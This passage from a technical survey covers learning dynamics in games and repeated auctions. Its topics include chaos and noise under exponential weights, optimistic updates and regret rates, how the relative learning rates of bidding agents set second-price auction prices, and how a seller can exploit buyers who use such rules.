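- Other regularisers: Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, obtain chaos for a much larger class of rules at any fixed learning rate, unless the game is fully symmetric. In some games a stable equilibrium and chaos exist side by side, so the outcome depends on where play starts.
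- Steeper costs: *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) lets the cost of each of two identical roads grow as traffic to the power p. Average cost can then approach 2^p times the minimum, or 16 times for p = 4. To keep play stable, the learning rate has to fall in inverse proportion to the highest possible cost.
- Different or adaptive rates: according to *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026), earlier studies found that complex behaviour persists in both cases. Discounting old payoffs, as the entropy bonus does, can prevent chaos under certain conditions.

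### Noise favours extremes

So far, players have reacted to each other's probabilities, but in an auction a bidder sees at most the bid that a rival actually made. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, study players who each draw an action every round and update on the action the other drew, still with full feedback.

This makes even the equilibrium unstable. In matching pennies, a drawn action makes one face earn exactly 1 more than the other, so each player's log odds move up or down by η every round. At η = 0.1, two players who start at 0.5 are each at 0.525 or 0.475 one round later. These steps add up like a random walk. After 1,000 rounds the log odds are typically about 3 away from zero, so a player chooses one face about 95% of the time.

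Bailey and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, players who use exponential weights at a fixed rate eventually spend almost all their time close to pure strategies (those that play one action with certainty). This is a stronger result than drift to the boundary, because a player with three or more actions could be on the boundary and still mix two of them.

The effect also occurs outside zero-sum games. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) adds persistent random noise to the payoffs that players observe. It works in continuous time, with regularisers that, like entropy, keep every probability above zero. In any game and at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time. The player may then move away, but keeps returning close to one pure strategy or another.

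This happens because the learner adds up the noise along with the payoffs. If two actions are equally good but the observed gap between them has a standard deviation of 1 each round, the gap between their totals has a standard deviation of √t after t rounds. Exponential weights at a fixed rate responds to this gap as if it reflected a real difference in payoffs, and the gap has no upper limit. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, the spread of the log odds would stay constant, so the noise would neither disappear nor dominate.

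Cauvin and colleagues show that if play under persistent noise converges, it converges to a pure Nash equilibrium. In a game without one, such as matching pennies, the players therefore keep moving between extremes. A set of pure strategies is stable and attracts nearby play exactly when it contains every reply that would improve a player's payoff.

Noise does no such damage at a strict equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone earns less. If the equilibrium action earns at least 0.2 more than any other and η = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of any other action by at most exp(−0.02), so they at least halve every 35 rounds. *Accelerated Regularized Learning in Finite N-Person Games* (Lotidis, Giannou and colleagues, 2024) speeds this up with momentum, which carries part of each round's change in the totals over to the next. Near a strict equilibrium, the probability of playing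 any other action then falls faster than any fixed percentage per round, even under bandit feedback.

### Counting the latest payoff twice

The loops in matching pennies widen because each player reacts to where the other has been. The optimistic update corrects for this by using the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones:

p_{t+1}(b) ∝ p_t(b) · exp(η · (2u_t(b) − u_{t−1}(b))).

The update subtracts u_{t−1}(b) to remove the previous forecast and counts u_t(b) twice, once as the new payoff and once as the new forecast. With equal starting weights, the probability of b is therefore proportional to exp(η · (U_t(b) + u_t(b))), which is ordinary exponential weights with the latest round counted twice.

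From the same start as before and at η = 1, two optimistic players have heads probabilities of 0.43 and 0.45 in round 5, 0.52 and 0.48 in round 11, and 0.49 and 0.51 in round 15. At low learning rates, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a fraction of about η²/8 a round, the same fraction by which it grows under the ordinary update. At learning rates above about 1.15, the forecast overshoots and the optimistic players also spiral outwards.

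The forecast also lowers regret, provided rivals change slowly. For a broad class of optimistic rules, Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire proved in 2015 a bound of the form

R(T) ≤ A/η + Bη · Σ (change in payoffs)² − (C/η) · Σ (change in own probabilities)²,

where the changes are from one round to the next and A, B and C don't depend on T. In the ordinary bound, every round adds a term proportional to η. Here a round adds something only if the payoffs differ from those of the round before.

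Suppose n players all use such a rule. Each player's probabilities move by at most about η per round, so each player's payoffs change by at most about nη. The middle term is then at most of order n²η³T. Balancing it against A/η gives a learning rate of order 1/(√n · T^(1/4)) and regret of order √n · T^(1/4).

The negative last term gives a stronger result for the players as a group. One player's movement causes the others' forecast errors, but it also lowers that player's own regret bound. If the learning rate is low enough relative to 1/n, the reductions cancel the errors, and the sum of all players' regrets stays below a constant however long the game lasts.

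### From √T to log T

A constant total regret doesn't keep each player's regret low, because one player's large negative regret can offset another's large positive regret. Individual regret determines how close the frequencies of play are to a coarse correlated equilibrium, so researchers have worked to reduce it. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025) traces their progress.

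In 2020, Chen and Peng improved on the 2015 rate for two players. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich proved in 2021 that regret under optimistic exponential weights grows only as a power of log T. Farina and co-authors reached log T in 2022 with a logarithmic regulariser, but their bound is proportional to the number of actions. Soleymani and colleagues' bound keeps the log T rate and grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of actions.

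| Rule | Regret per player, without constants |
| --- | --- |
| Exponential weights, against anyone | √(T · ln N) |
| Optimistic rules, 2015 | √n · T^(1/4), times the size of the regulariser |
| Optimistic exponential weights, two players, 2020 | (ln N)^(5/6) · T^(1/6) |
| Optimistic exponential weights, 2021 | n · ln N · (ln T)⁴ |
| Optimistic rule with a logarithmic regulariser, 2022 | n · N · ln T |
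| Cautious optimistic exponential weights, 2025 | n · (ln N)² · ln T |

Here N is the number of actions each player has, and every row after the first assumes that all the players follow the rule.

The last three formulas improve on the first only in very long games. For two players with 101 actions each and 10,000 rounds, the first gives 215 and the last three give about 66,000, 1,900 and 390. Ignoring constants, the 2025 rate falls below √(T · ln N) after about 45,000 rounds. The 2021 rate takes more than ten trillion rounds, and Soleymani and colleagues say that its proof has extremely large hidden constants. These are all upper bounds, and actual regret can be far lower, as it was in matching pennies.

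The 2025 method, Cautious Optimism, slows the learning of players who are too far ahead. Each learner tracks its regret against every fixed action and lowers its learning rate when even the largest regret is very negative, which means it is doing much better than any fixed action. It raises the rate again when its lead shrinks. It sets the rate each round by solving a small optimisation problem based on the current regrets, which takes little more computation than the ordinary update.

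Slowing down a winning player stops that player's regret from becoming so negative that it leaves room for large positive regret elsewhere. Earlier rules either fixed the learning rate or only lowered it, but in 2002 Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso had proposed a similar principle, "win or learn fast", which raises the rate of a losing player. It worked in small games but lacked comparable guarantees for general ones.

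Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina's *Cautious Optimism* (2025) generalises the method to many regularisers. Players can use different ones, and each still has regret of order log T. The same settings also keep the sum of their regrets constant, whereas the 2015 analysis needed different learning rates for its individual and total guarantees. A bidder whose rivals don't follow the method still has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which matters in an auction because nobody can require competitors to use a particular rule.

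By contrast, a 2022 method called Clairvoyant MWU has low regret only if everyone keeps to a shared timetable, and a single player who starts a round late can disrupt the scheme. The players use most rounds to signal their next moves to each other, so the low-regret guarantee covers only about T/log T of the T rounds.

### How long the last iterate takes

Low regret still only concerns totals over all rounds, and a bidder may care more about the last iterate, the distribution it is playing now. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the last iterate of optimistic exponential weights converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Lazarsfeld and co-authors note that this proof requires the equilibrium to be unique. In 2021, Wei and co-authors showed that the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, but the factor depends on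 the game and can be extremely close to 1.

Cai and co-authors showed in 2024 that, for every horizon T, there is a zero-sum game with two actions per player in which the last iterate is still a fixed distance from equilibrium after T rounds. They measured distance by the duality gap, the total amount the two players could gain by switching to their best replies.

*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) explains the cause. At a low enough learning rate, each round reduces the relative entropy by an amount proportional to η² times the variance of each player's payoffs under its own current probabilities. A player who chooses one action 99.9% of the time has almost no variance in its payoffs, so the pair makes almost no progress, even if it is far from equilibrium. This happens most when the equilibrium is close to a pure strategy,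 because the path then spends many rounds near the boundary.

In one of their simulations, at η = 0.2, the players converged to an equilibrium at 0.5 well within 1,500 rounds. Convergence was much slower in another game, where both players choose their first action with probability 0.9 in equilibrium. In the hardest games, the number of rounds needed grows like exp(1/δ), where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. This factor is about 7 for δ = 0.5, 22,000 for δ = 0.1 and 485 million for δ = 0.05. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds, so a better analysis of the same rule can't remove this dependence.

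The results are better for a bidder who cares more about payoffs than probabilities. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that when each player has two actions and starts from equal probabilities, at least one of the first T rounds has a duality gap of order 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier rate was T^(−1/6). When the gap is small, the players have little to gain by switching strategies. Yet in some of these games, every iterate in the same period is still at least 1/3 away from the equilibrium probabilities. The guarantee also doesn't identify the round with the small gap, which need not be the latest one.

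### Paying for stability with entropy

Adding an entropy bonus of τ · H(p) to each round's payoff also damps the loops, because it pulls both players away from the boundary. In matching pennies, the ordinary update with τ = 0.1 converges at any learning rate below about 0.77. At η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.9% a round, seven times as fast as with the optimistic update without the bonus.

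In a two-player zero-sum game, the bonus also creates a unique equilibrium, called the quantal response equilibrium. At this equilibrium, each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where payoff is the action's expected payoff against the other player's probabilities. Methods that combine the bonus with a look-ahead step reduce the distance to this equilibrium by at least a fixed percentage per round.

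However, the target isn't the equilibrium of the original game, although the two coincide in matching pennies because its equilibrium already has equal probabilities. Suppose instead that the matcher earns 1 for agreeing on heads and 0.25 for agreeing on tails, and the mismatcher loses whatever the matcher earns. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose heads with probability 0.2. With τ = 0.1, the target moves to 0.34 for the matcher and 0.15 for the mismatcher. With τ = 0.01, the target is much closer to the equilibrium, at 0.21 and 0.19, but the smaller bonus also damps much less. In ordinary matching pennies, a bonus of that size steadies the players only at learning rates below about 0.08.

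*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) avoids this bias by omitting the regularising term. It studies zero-sum games built from people's preferences between language model answers. These preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. If some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability, then after an initial phase, optimistic exponential weights shrinks the distance to equilibrium by a fixed percentage per round. The choice between optimism and an entropy bonus depends on the game. Optimism adds no bias but can stall when some probabilities are close to zero. The entropy bonus keeps probabilities away from zero but shifts the point to which the players converge.

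## Bidding agents against one another: how relative learning rates set prices

Two bidders who both use exponential weights in a second-price auction can settle on a price below what truthful bidding would produce, by an amount that depends on which of them learns faster. This happens because the losing bidder stops receiving payoffs that distinguish one bid from another, so it stops learning before it has learned to bid its value. The cycling described in the previous section is not the cause.

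### How the loser stops learning

Kolumbus and Nisan study two such bidders, each a software agent that bids for a user and has full feedback. Each user reports a value once, v for the high bidder and w for the low bidder, and neither agent bids above the value it received. They prove that in the long run the high bidder wins, but its average price stays strictly below w, the price it would pay if both agents learned to bid truthfully.

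The proof has four steps.

1. In every round, a bid of w earns the low bidder at least as much as any other bid, so its probability never falls. If w is 0.5 and bids are in whole cents, there are 51 possible bids, and the low bidder bids 0.50 with probability at least 1/51 in every round.
2. Whenever it does, any bid above w earns the high bidder v − w, while any bid below w earns nothing. The high bidder's low bids therefore lose probability exponentially, and the expected number of rounds in which it makes one is finite, even if the game never ends.
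3. In all other rounds the high bidder bids above w, and every bid on the low bidder's list loses. Such rounds leave the low bidder's probabilities unchanged, so its distribution eventually stops moving.
4. By then, the gaps between the low bidder's totals are still finite. Every bid from 0 to w therefore keeps a positive probability for good, though higher bids are at least as likely as lower ones.

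The high bidder's bids above w all win at the same price, so their weights stay equal and the bidder ends up choosing among them uniformly. In a simulation of five million auctions with values 1 and 0.5, the high bidder's bids spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The low bidder's bids covered the range from 0 to 0.5, with more near the top. Follow the leader with added noise gave similar results, whether or not it discounted old payoffs.

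Both agents have no regret here, even though the low bidder ends up earning nothing. Any pair of bids with one above w and the other below it is a Nash equilibrium, and the learning rule does not favour the truthful equilibrium.

A version with only two bids per bidder shows the size of the effect. The item is worth 1 to the high bidder, who can bid 0 or 1, and 0.5 to the low bidder, who can bid 0 or 0.5. A coin toss breaks ties. Whatever the low bidder does, the high bidder earns 0.5 more by bidding 1 than by bidding 0, so after t rounds it still bids 0 with probability 1/(exp(0.5ηt) + 1). If the learning rate is low, the high bidder is expected to bid 0 in about (ln 2)/(0.5η) rounds over the whole game, or 139 rounds at η = 0.01.

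The low bidder learns something only in those 139 rounds. In each of them, a bid of 0.5 wins and earns 0.5, while a bid of 0 ties and earns 0.25 on average. The truthful bid's lead in total earnings therefore stops growing at about 35. Multiplying that lead by η gives log odds of 0.35, so the low bidder ends up bidding 0.5 with probability 0.59 and 0 otherwise. The average price is then 0.29 instead of 0.5. Lowering both learning rates doesn't change this, because the high bidder makes more low bids but the low bidder reacts less to each one.

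### Reporting a false value to one's own agent

A price below w gives some users a reason to lie to their own agents. Kolumbus and Nisan simulate 50,000 auctions between the agents of two users, who value the item at 0.4 and 0.5. If both report truthfully, the first user's agent almost always loses. If the first user instead reports a value well above 0.5, the agent wins at a price low enough for a profit, and the item goes to the user who values it less. In the two-bid example, a report of 1 would lead to an average price of 0.29 and give this user a profit of 0.11 a round.

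A user earns more by reporting a higher value. The agent calculates payoffs from the reported value, so at a fixed learning rate, exaggerating the value has the same effect as learning faster. In the two-bid example, an agent with a reported value of 10 abandons its low bid at least ten times as quickly as one with a reported value of 1. The agent with the lower value then learns almost nothing, and the price falls to about 0.25. Kolumbus and Nisan similarly find that revenue approaches half of the lower reported value. If the agent scaled its learning rate to the reported value, as the regret bound implies it should, most of this advantage would disappear.

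Kolumbus and Nisan treat the choice of reports as a game between the users. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value allowed and the other reports anything lower. Truthful reporting is a best reply only for a user whose agent will lose anyway. The lower report could be almost anything, so the revenue could be too. They expect a smaller loss in real advertising auctions, which have many bidders with varying values, but they don't think it is clearly small.

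### When one agent learns faster

Kolumbus and Nisan implicitly assume that both agents learn at the same rate. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) lets the rates differ. It also covers other deterministic truthful auctions, such as a second-price auction with a reserve price, below which the seller keeps the item. In these auctions, the bids alone determine the winner, and no bid ever earns more than the truthful one.

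Let the winner be the bidder who would win if both bid truthfully, and let the other be the runner-up. Their learning rates are η_W and η_R, and both may depend on the horizon T. Aggarwal and colleagues prove two results about what happens as T grows:

- If η_R/η_W stays below some constant, then with probability at least 99% the runner-up keeps a positive probability on every bid up to its value, so its average bid is too low.
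- If η_R/η_W grows without limit, the runner-up's probability of bidding its value tends to 1.

Both rates must fall more slowly than 1/T and faster than 1/log T. The usual rate, of order 1/√T, meets both conditions. In either case, the winner learns to make only winning bids.

The proof divides the game into epochs whose length is a constant times 1/η_W. The runner-up bids its value with at least a fixed probability in every round, which happens on the order of 1/η_W times per epoch. Each of these rounds multiplies the odds of the winner's low bids by exp(−η_W · profit), where the profit is what the winner earns against a truthful runner-up. Over an epoch, η_W cancels in the exponent, so the low bids lose at least a fixed fraction of their probability. Their probability therefore shrinks at least geometrically from epoch to epoch, and the winner bids too low in only on the order of 1/η_W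 rounds in total.

The runner-up learns only in those rounds, so its truthful bid gains a total lead of at most a constant times 1/η_W. The runner-up multiplies this lead by its own rate, so the log odds of its truthful bid are at most a constant times η_R/η_W, and the odds are bounded if this ratio is bounded.

The proof for a growing ratio η_R/η_W needs only the first epoch. The winner hasn't yet had time to abandon its low bids, so it makes about 1/η_W of them, which gives the runner-up's truthful bid a lead of at least a constant times 1/η_W. The runner-up's log odds of bidding truthfully therefore grow with η_R/η_W, and by the end of the epoch it bids truthfully almost every time.

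In the two-bid example, the log odds of the truthful bid are exactly (η_R/η_W) · (ln 2)/2 in the limit of low learning rates.

| Runner-up's rate divided by winner's rate | Probability of a truthful bid | Average price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The two results differ sharply only in the limit. At a constant ratio of 10, the runner-up never becomes fully truthful, yet the seller receives 97% of the second price. Ordinary tuning won't produce such a high ratio by itself. If each bidder scales its rate to its own value, the runner-up in this example learns only twice as fast, and the price is 0.33.

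No one can choose the rates to suit these roles, either, if the bidders don't yet know who will be the runner-up. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that when the agents' rates are fixed before the values are drawn from a common distribution, the runner-up fails to become truthful at least half the time. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that, under standard assumptions and with rational bidders, a second-price auction with a suitable reserve price earns the seller as much as any auction can. Aggarwal and colleagues show that with learning bidders and uniformly distributed values, this auction earns less than Myerson's theory predicts, even as T grows without limit.

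### Small amounts of randomness in the auction

The runner-up needs rounds in which its choice of bid affects its payoff, and the seller can provide them. Aggarwal and colleagues call an auction strictly truthful if bidding one's value earns strictly more than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. In their example, the staircase auction, the seller picks one of two bidders at random, ignoring the bids, and gives that bidder the item with probability equal to its bid. The seller sets payments that make truthful bidding optimal.

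The seller can get the same result by drawing a price uniformly between 0 and 1 and selling to the chosen bidder if its bid is at least that price. A bidder who bids below its value misses some profitable purchases, and one who bids above it makes some unprofitable ones. Bidding b instead of the true value v therefore loses (v − b)²/4 a round on average. For example, a bidder with value 0.5 who bids 0.4 loses an average of 0.0025 a round, even against a rival who always bids 1.

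If the seller ran the staircase auction in every round, truthful bidders with values 1 and 0.5 would bring in about 0.31 a round, compared with 0.5 in a second-price auction, because the seller would sometimes sell to the lower-value bidder or not at all. But the seller can run the staircase auction with a small probability q and the second-price auction otherwise, and the combined auction is still strictly truthful. As T grows, q can shrink towards zero and every mean-based bidder still learns to bid the value its user reported. A user then has almost nothing to gain from a false report, because rival agents end up bidding their own reported values whatever this user reports.

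To measure what the teaching costs the seller, Aggarwal and colleagues compare the seller's revenue with what a second-price auction would earn from truthful bidders over the same T rounds. If the bidders' learning rates are about 1/√T, the truthful bid needs a lead of about √T, which the staircase auction builds at a rate proportional to q. The low prices therefore last for about √T/q rounds, and the random sales cost about qT over the whole game. These two costs are equal at q = T^(−1/4), which makes the total loss about T^(3/4). Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, in general, no single truthful auction repeated in every round can do better.

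A seller who may change the auction once can reduce the loss to about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The seller runs the staircase auction until both bidders bid truthfully, then switches permanently to the second-price auction. The truthful bid keeps its lead after the switch because no other bid earns more. The seller has to choose the round of the switch in advance, because bidders might otherwise have a reason to influence it. Further changes don't improve the order of the loss, because during roughly the first √T rounds the bidders haven't learned enough to bid truthfully in any auction.

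Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000, but these figures leave out the severe effect of the grid. The bound for the staircase auction is proportional to the square of the number of bids on the grid, because neighbouring bids earn nearly the same. With 100 bids, the bound is of order 10,000√T, which is more than the seller could earn in total until about the hundred-millionth round. A coarser grid would speed up learning, as would accepting bids within a few cents of the value.

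### Why first-price auctions behave differently

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so if the low bidder's bids drift down, the winner can save money by lowering its bid too. Once it does, the low bidder can again earn something by bidding higher, and this competition pushes the bids back up.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based, no-regret bidders converge to a coarse correlated equilibrium, the price is close to w. If v exceeds w by much more than one grid step, the bidder with the higher value also wins almost every time. The proof starts from what they call a co-undominated equilibrium, in which no bidder makes a bid if another would do at least as well against every bid the rival makes and better against some. An inferior bid's total payoff keeps falling further behind, so a mean-based learner almost never plays it.

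This excludes the low-price equilibrium from the first section, in which two bidders with value 1 always make the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability. When both bid 0, each earns 0.5 on average from the coin toss, but a bid of 0.01 would have earned 0.99. Against the other three bids, 0 and 0.01 both lose. Bidding 0 therefore earns about 0.12 less per round on average than bidding 0.01, so a mean-based learner stops bidding 0.

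The general argument starts from the lowest bid that each bidder still makes. If these two bids are equal and well below w, raising one of them by one step turns ties into wins. If they differ, the lower one never wins, while some other bid would earn a profit. Either way, one bidder is still making a bid that a mean-based learner would have dropped. The high bidder's bids must therefore lie between two steps below w and one step above it.

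In simulations with values 1 and 0.5, the price settled near 0.5. When both values were 1, it rose very slowly to nearly 1. To the users, this first-price auction looks like a second-price auction, because the winner pays the loser's reported value. They therefore have no reason to misreport their values to their agents, apart from gains that vanish over time, even though bidders in a first-price auction have to shade their bids. In the second-price auction, which is designed to reward honesty, users do gain by misreporting to their agents.

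### When convergence is guaranteed

The first-price theorem assumes that play converges. Deng and colleagues find that, for bidders with fixed whole-number values, whether play converges depends on how many bidders share the highest value.

If all bidders value the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 0, a bid of 0 ties and earns at most 5, while a bid of 1 wins and earns 9. Against higher rival bids, 0 earns nothing, and 1 earns at least as much. The bidders therefore learn to avoid 0. Once bids of 0 are rare, 2 is better than 1 for the same reason, and the elimination continues upwards through 7. At 8, the comparison depends on the number of bidders. A bid of 8 in a two-way tie earns 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as winning outright with 9. In a three-way tie it earns only 2/3, so three bidders move on to 9.

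Deng and colleagues prove for any mean-based learner that:

- with three or more bidders at the highest value, all of them end up bidding one unit below it, and their probabilities converge as well
- with two, they bid either one or two units below it in almost all rounds, but some mean-based rules keep returning to other probabilities
- with one, play may never settle on an equilibrium

Their proof doesn't give a useful estimate of how long this takes. It proceeds through the bids in stages, and each stage multiplies the required length of the game by at least 8NV, where N here is the number of bidders and V the highest possible value. For two bidders with a value of 10, there are seven stages and each multiplies the length by at least 160, which makes the game more than 10¹⁵ times as long.

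In the example with a single highest value, three bidders value the item at 10, 7 and 7 and follow the leader. The first always bids 7, while the other two cycle through the pairs (6, 1), (1, 6) and (1, 1). These two lose every time, so all their bids have earned zero and a tie-breaking rule can choose any of them. In the third round of each cycle, the first bidder could have won with a bid of 2, so the bids aren't in equilibrium. But a fixed bid of 2 would have won only once every three rounds and earned an average of 8/3 a round, less than the 3 it earns with 7. Simulations by Deng and colleagues show that exponential weights can also fail to settle when only one bidder has the highest value. In the follow-the-leader example, though, the seller still collects 7, the second-highest value, in every round.

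Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, remove the conditions on ties and convergence, but for a different learning rule, online gradient ascent. This is the greedy rule with a quadratic penalty from the section on regularisers. If the two bidders with the highest values both use it with suitable learning rates, average revenue in the limit is at least the second-highest value minus two grid steps. If the highest value exceeds the second-highest by more than two grid steps, average revenue converges to the second-highest value. The other bidders can bid in any way, as long as they bid below their values.

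The proof also eliminates low bids one after another, but it can't use the mean-based property, which online gradient ascent lacks. In some games, a player using gradient ascent keeps choosing actions that always earn less than another action. Ahunbay and colleagues therefore construct functions of the bidders' probabilities whose long-run behaviour is possible only if the low bids become rare. Their bidders react to their rivals' full probability distributions, which a real auction doesn't reveal. No comparable unconditional result exists for exponential weights.

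### Two advertising slots

First-price rules don't always protect the seller. Kolumbus and Nisan also simulate a generalised first-price auction with two bidders and two advertising slots. The top slot brings one click and the bottom slot half a click on average. The higher bidder gets the top slot, and each bidder pays its own bid per click. If a click is worth 1 to both bidders, the two slots are worth 1.5 together.

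With exponential weights, the two bids rise together in small steps, each agent slightly outbidding the other. When the price of a click reaches about 0.5, the top slot earns an agent no more than the bottom slot would at a bid of 0. One agent then drops its bid to 0, the other follows, and the bids start rising again. The bids never settle and are almost equal in nearly every round, whereas in the Nash equilibrium the two bidders randomise independently.

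The users can gain much more by misreporting. In the equilibrium of the reporting game, one user reports as high a value as possible and the other reports about 0.54. The first user's agent then nearly always wins the top slot at a low price, and the second user's agent usually bids 0 and takes the bottom slot almost for free.

| Outcome per round | Users' total payoff | Auctioneer's revenue | Auctioneer's share |
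| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Learning agents, truthful reports | 1.04 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Learning agents, equilibrium reports | 1.33 | 0.17 | 11% |

In the last row, the users keep 89% of the value. Kolumbus and Nisan compare the auctioneer's 11% with 50% and 46%, but those are the revenues of 0.50 and 0.46, not shares of 1.5. The formulas behind the last two rows fit the simulations closely, but Kolumbus and Nisan have no proof that exponential weights leads to these bids.

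The user who reports the high value earns about 0.83 and the other earns 0.50, so each would prefer to report the high value. If both report very high values, both lose money. The low revenue therefore depends on the users somehow agreeing on which of them reports the high value.

### Values that change every round

The problem in second-price auctions largely disappears if the same bidder doesn't always lose. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies bidders who each draw a new value in every round. After an initial phase of random bidding, each bidder runs a separate copy of a mean-based rule for each possible value. If the highest rival value can be any point on the grid, every bidder will, with high probability, start bidding truthfully and continue to do so.

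Random values help because every bidding error eventually costs the bidder money. A bidder who bids 0.3 for an item it values at 0.5 will sooner or later lose to a rival who bids 0.4, and miss a profit. With fixed values of 1 and 0.5, the bidder with the lower value soon stops facing rival bids that fall between its own bid and its value.

An initial phase of random bidding also affects the price. In the two-bid example, 5,000 such rounds at η = 0.01 would give the low bidder's truthful bid a lead of about 625, making it about 500 times as likely as a bid of 0. The price would then be 0.499 from that point on, even though the values never change. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that truthful bidding needs randomness, whether from the values or from the auction itself.

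Feng and colleagues also study a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. Each learns to bid about half its value, as in the standard equilibrium, so the seller earns half the higher value, or 1/3 on average. In a second-price auction with truthful bidders, the seller earns the lower value, which also averages 1/3. The two formats can therefore produce the same revenue when values change every round, whereas the first-price auction produces more when values are fixed.

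Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, tested how robust these outcomes are under bandit feedback. They first simulated two bidders, each with a fixed value of 1 and a grid of bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Each experiment ran for 500,000 first-price auctions and was repeated 100 times. When both bidders used Exp3, the version of exponential weights for bandit feedback, their bids quickly reached the Nash bids of 0.90 to 0.95.

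Banchio and Skrzypacz had earlier found much lower prices when both bidders used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each bid's long-run payoff and usually makes the bid with the highest estimate. Bichler and colleagues reproduced this result when the initial estimates were far too optimistic, but bidders whose estimates started at zero reached the Nash equilibrium. A Q-learner also bid much higher against Exp3 than against a copy of itself.

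They then looked at what bidders maximise. An advertiser often gives a bidding firm a budget and judges it by return on investment, the profit divided by the price paid. Truthful bidding remains optimal under this objective in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, a lower price both raises the profit and reduces the amount it is divided by, so bidders shade their bids more than they would to maximise profit. With two bidders, uniform values and a reserve price of 0.05, a bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.50 to maximise profit and 0.25 to maximise return on investment.

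In simulations with three bidders, new values in each round and ten million rounds, Exp3 learned these equilibrium bids. First-price and second-price auctions earned the seller about the same from profit maximisers, but the first-price auction earned clearly less from bidders who maximised return on investment. Even if only one of two bidders has that objective, the equilibrium revenue can fall by 30% when the seller switches from second-price to first-price. Some advertising exchanges reported losing revenue after the switch. Bichler and colleagues argue that collusion between learning algorithms need not be the reason for these losses, but advertisers' values are private and the market changed in other ways at the same time, so sales records alone can't show the cause.

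## How a seller who knows the rule can exploit it, and the defences

The sellers in the previous section mostly kept the auction rules fixed. A seller who can change them from round to round can earn much more from bidders who use exponential weights, which favour bids with high cumulative payoffs. A bid that did well early keeps its lead for a long time, so the bidder goes on making it after it starts to lose money.

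Braverman and colleagues worked out how far a seller can exploit the rule when there is only one buyer. This case can arise in practice. Search engines generally don't publish how they set reserve prices, so a startup that is the only bidder for its own name faces a seller who may adjust the price in response to its bids.

### Free first, expensive later

In their example, the buyer's value is drawn afresh each round. It is 1/4 with probability 1/2, and 1/2 or 1 with probability 1/4 each, so it averages 1/2. The buyer runs a separate copy of exponential weights for each value. The seller knows the probabilities but not the value in any particular round. If the seller posts the same price every round, a price of 1/4 always sells, a price of 1/2 sells half the time and a price of 1 sells a quarter of the time. Each of these brings in T/4 over T rounds, and no other fixed price does better.

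Suppose instead that the buyer can bid 0, which gets nothing and costs nothing, or 1, which always gets the item. The item is free for the first T/2 rounds and costs 1 from then on. All three copies quickly learn to bid 1 while the item is free. What they do after the price rises depends on the value:

- At a value of 1, the buyer breaks even, so the bid of 1 keeps its lead and the buyer makes it to the end.
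- At a value of 1/2, the bid gained 1/2 a round in the first half and loses 1/2 a round in the second. Its total reaches zero only in the last round, so here too the buyer bids 1 to the end.
- At a value of 1/4, the bid gained 1/4 a round and now loses 3/4. The lead took T/2 rounds to build and lasts only T/6, so the buyer switches to 0 at round 2T/3.

| Value | Share of rounds | Worth of items received | Payments | Buyer's profit |
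| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | T/12 | T/12 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | T/8 | T/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | T/4 | T/8 | T/8 |
| Total | | 11T/24 | T/3 | T/8 |

The seller earns T/3 instead of T/4. The buyer has no regret, because at each value no constant bid would have earned more. Its profit is T/8, which is less than the T/4 it would have made at a fixed price of 1/4 but the same as at a fixed price of 1/2. Because of the free rounds, the buyer gets the item more often than it would at a fixed price of 1/2, and the seller collects all the extra value.

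Paying 1 for something worth 1/4 looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer can't tell whether the expensive rounds are the new norm or an anomaly. A rule that dropped a good bid after a few bad rounds would be reacting to noise.

### Taking nearly the whole value

The buyer's average value is 1/2, so T/3 is still less than the T/2 available. The seller can get almost all of the T/2 by offering many options, each with three stages. The buyer who picks an option gets nothing in the first stage, the item for free in the second, and the item at a price of 1 in the third. The seller staggers the stages so that each option becomes free just as the price of the previous one rises to 1.

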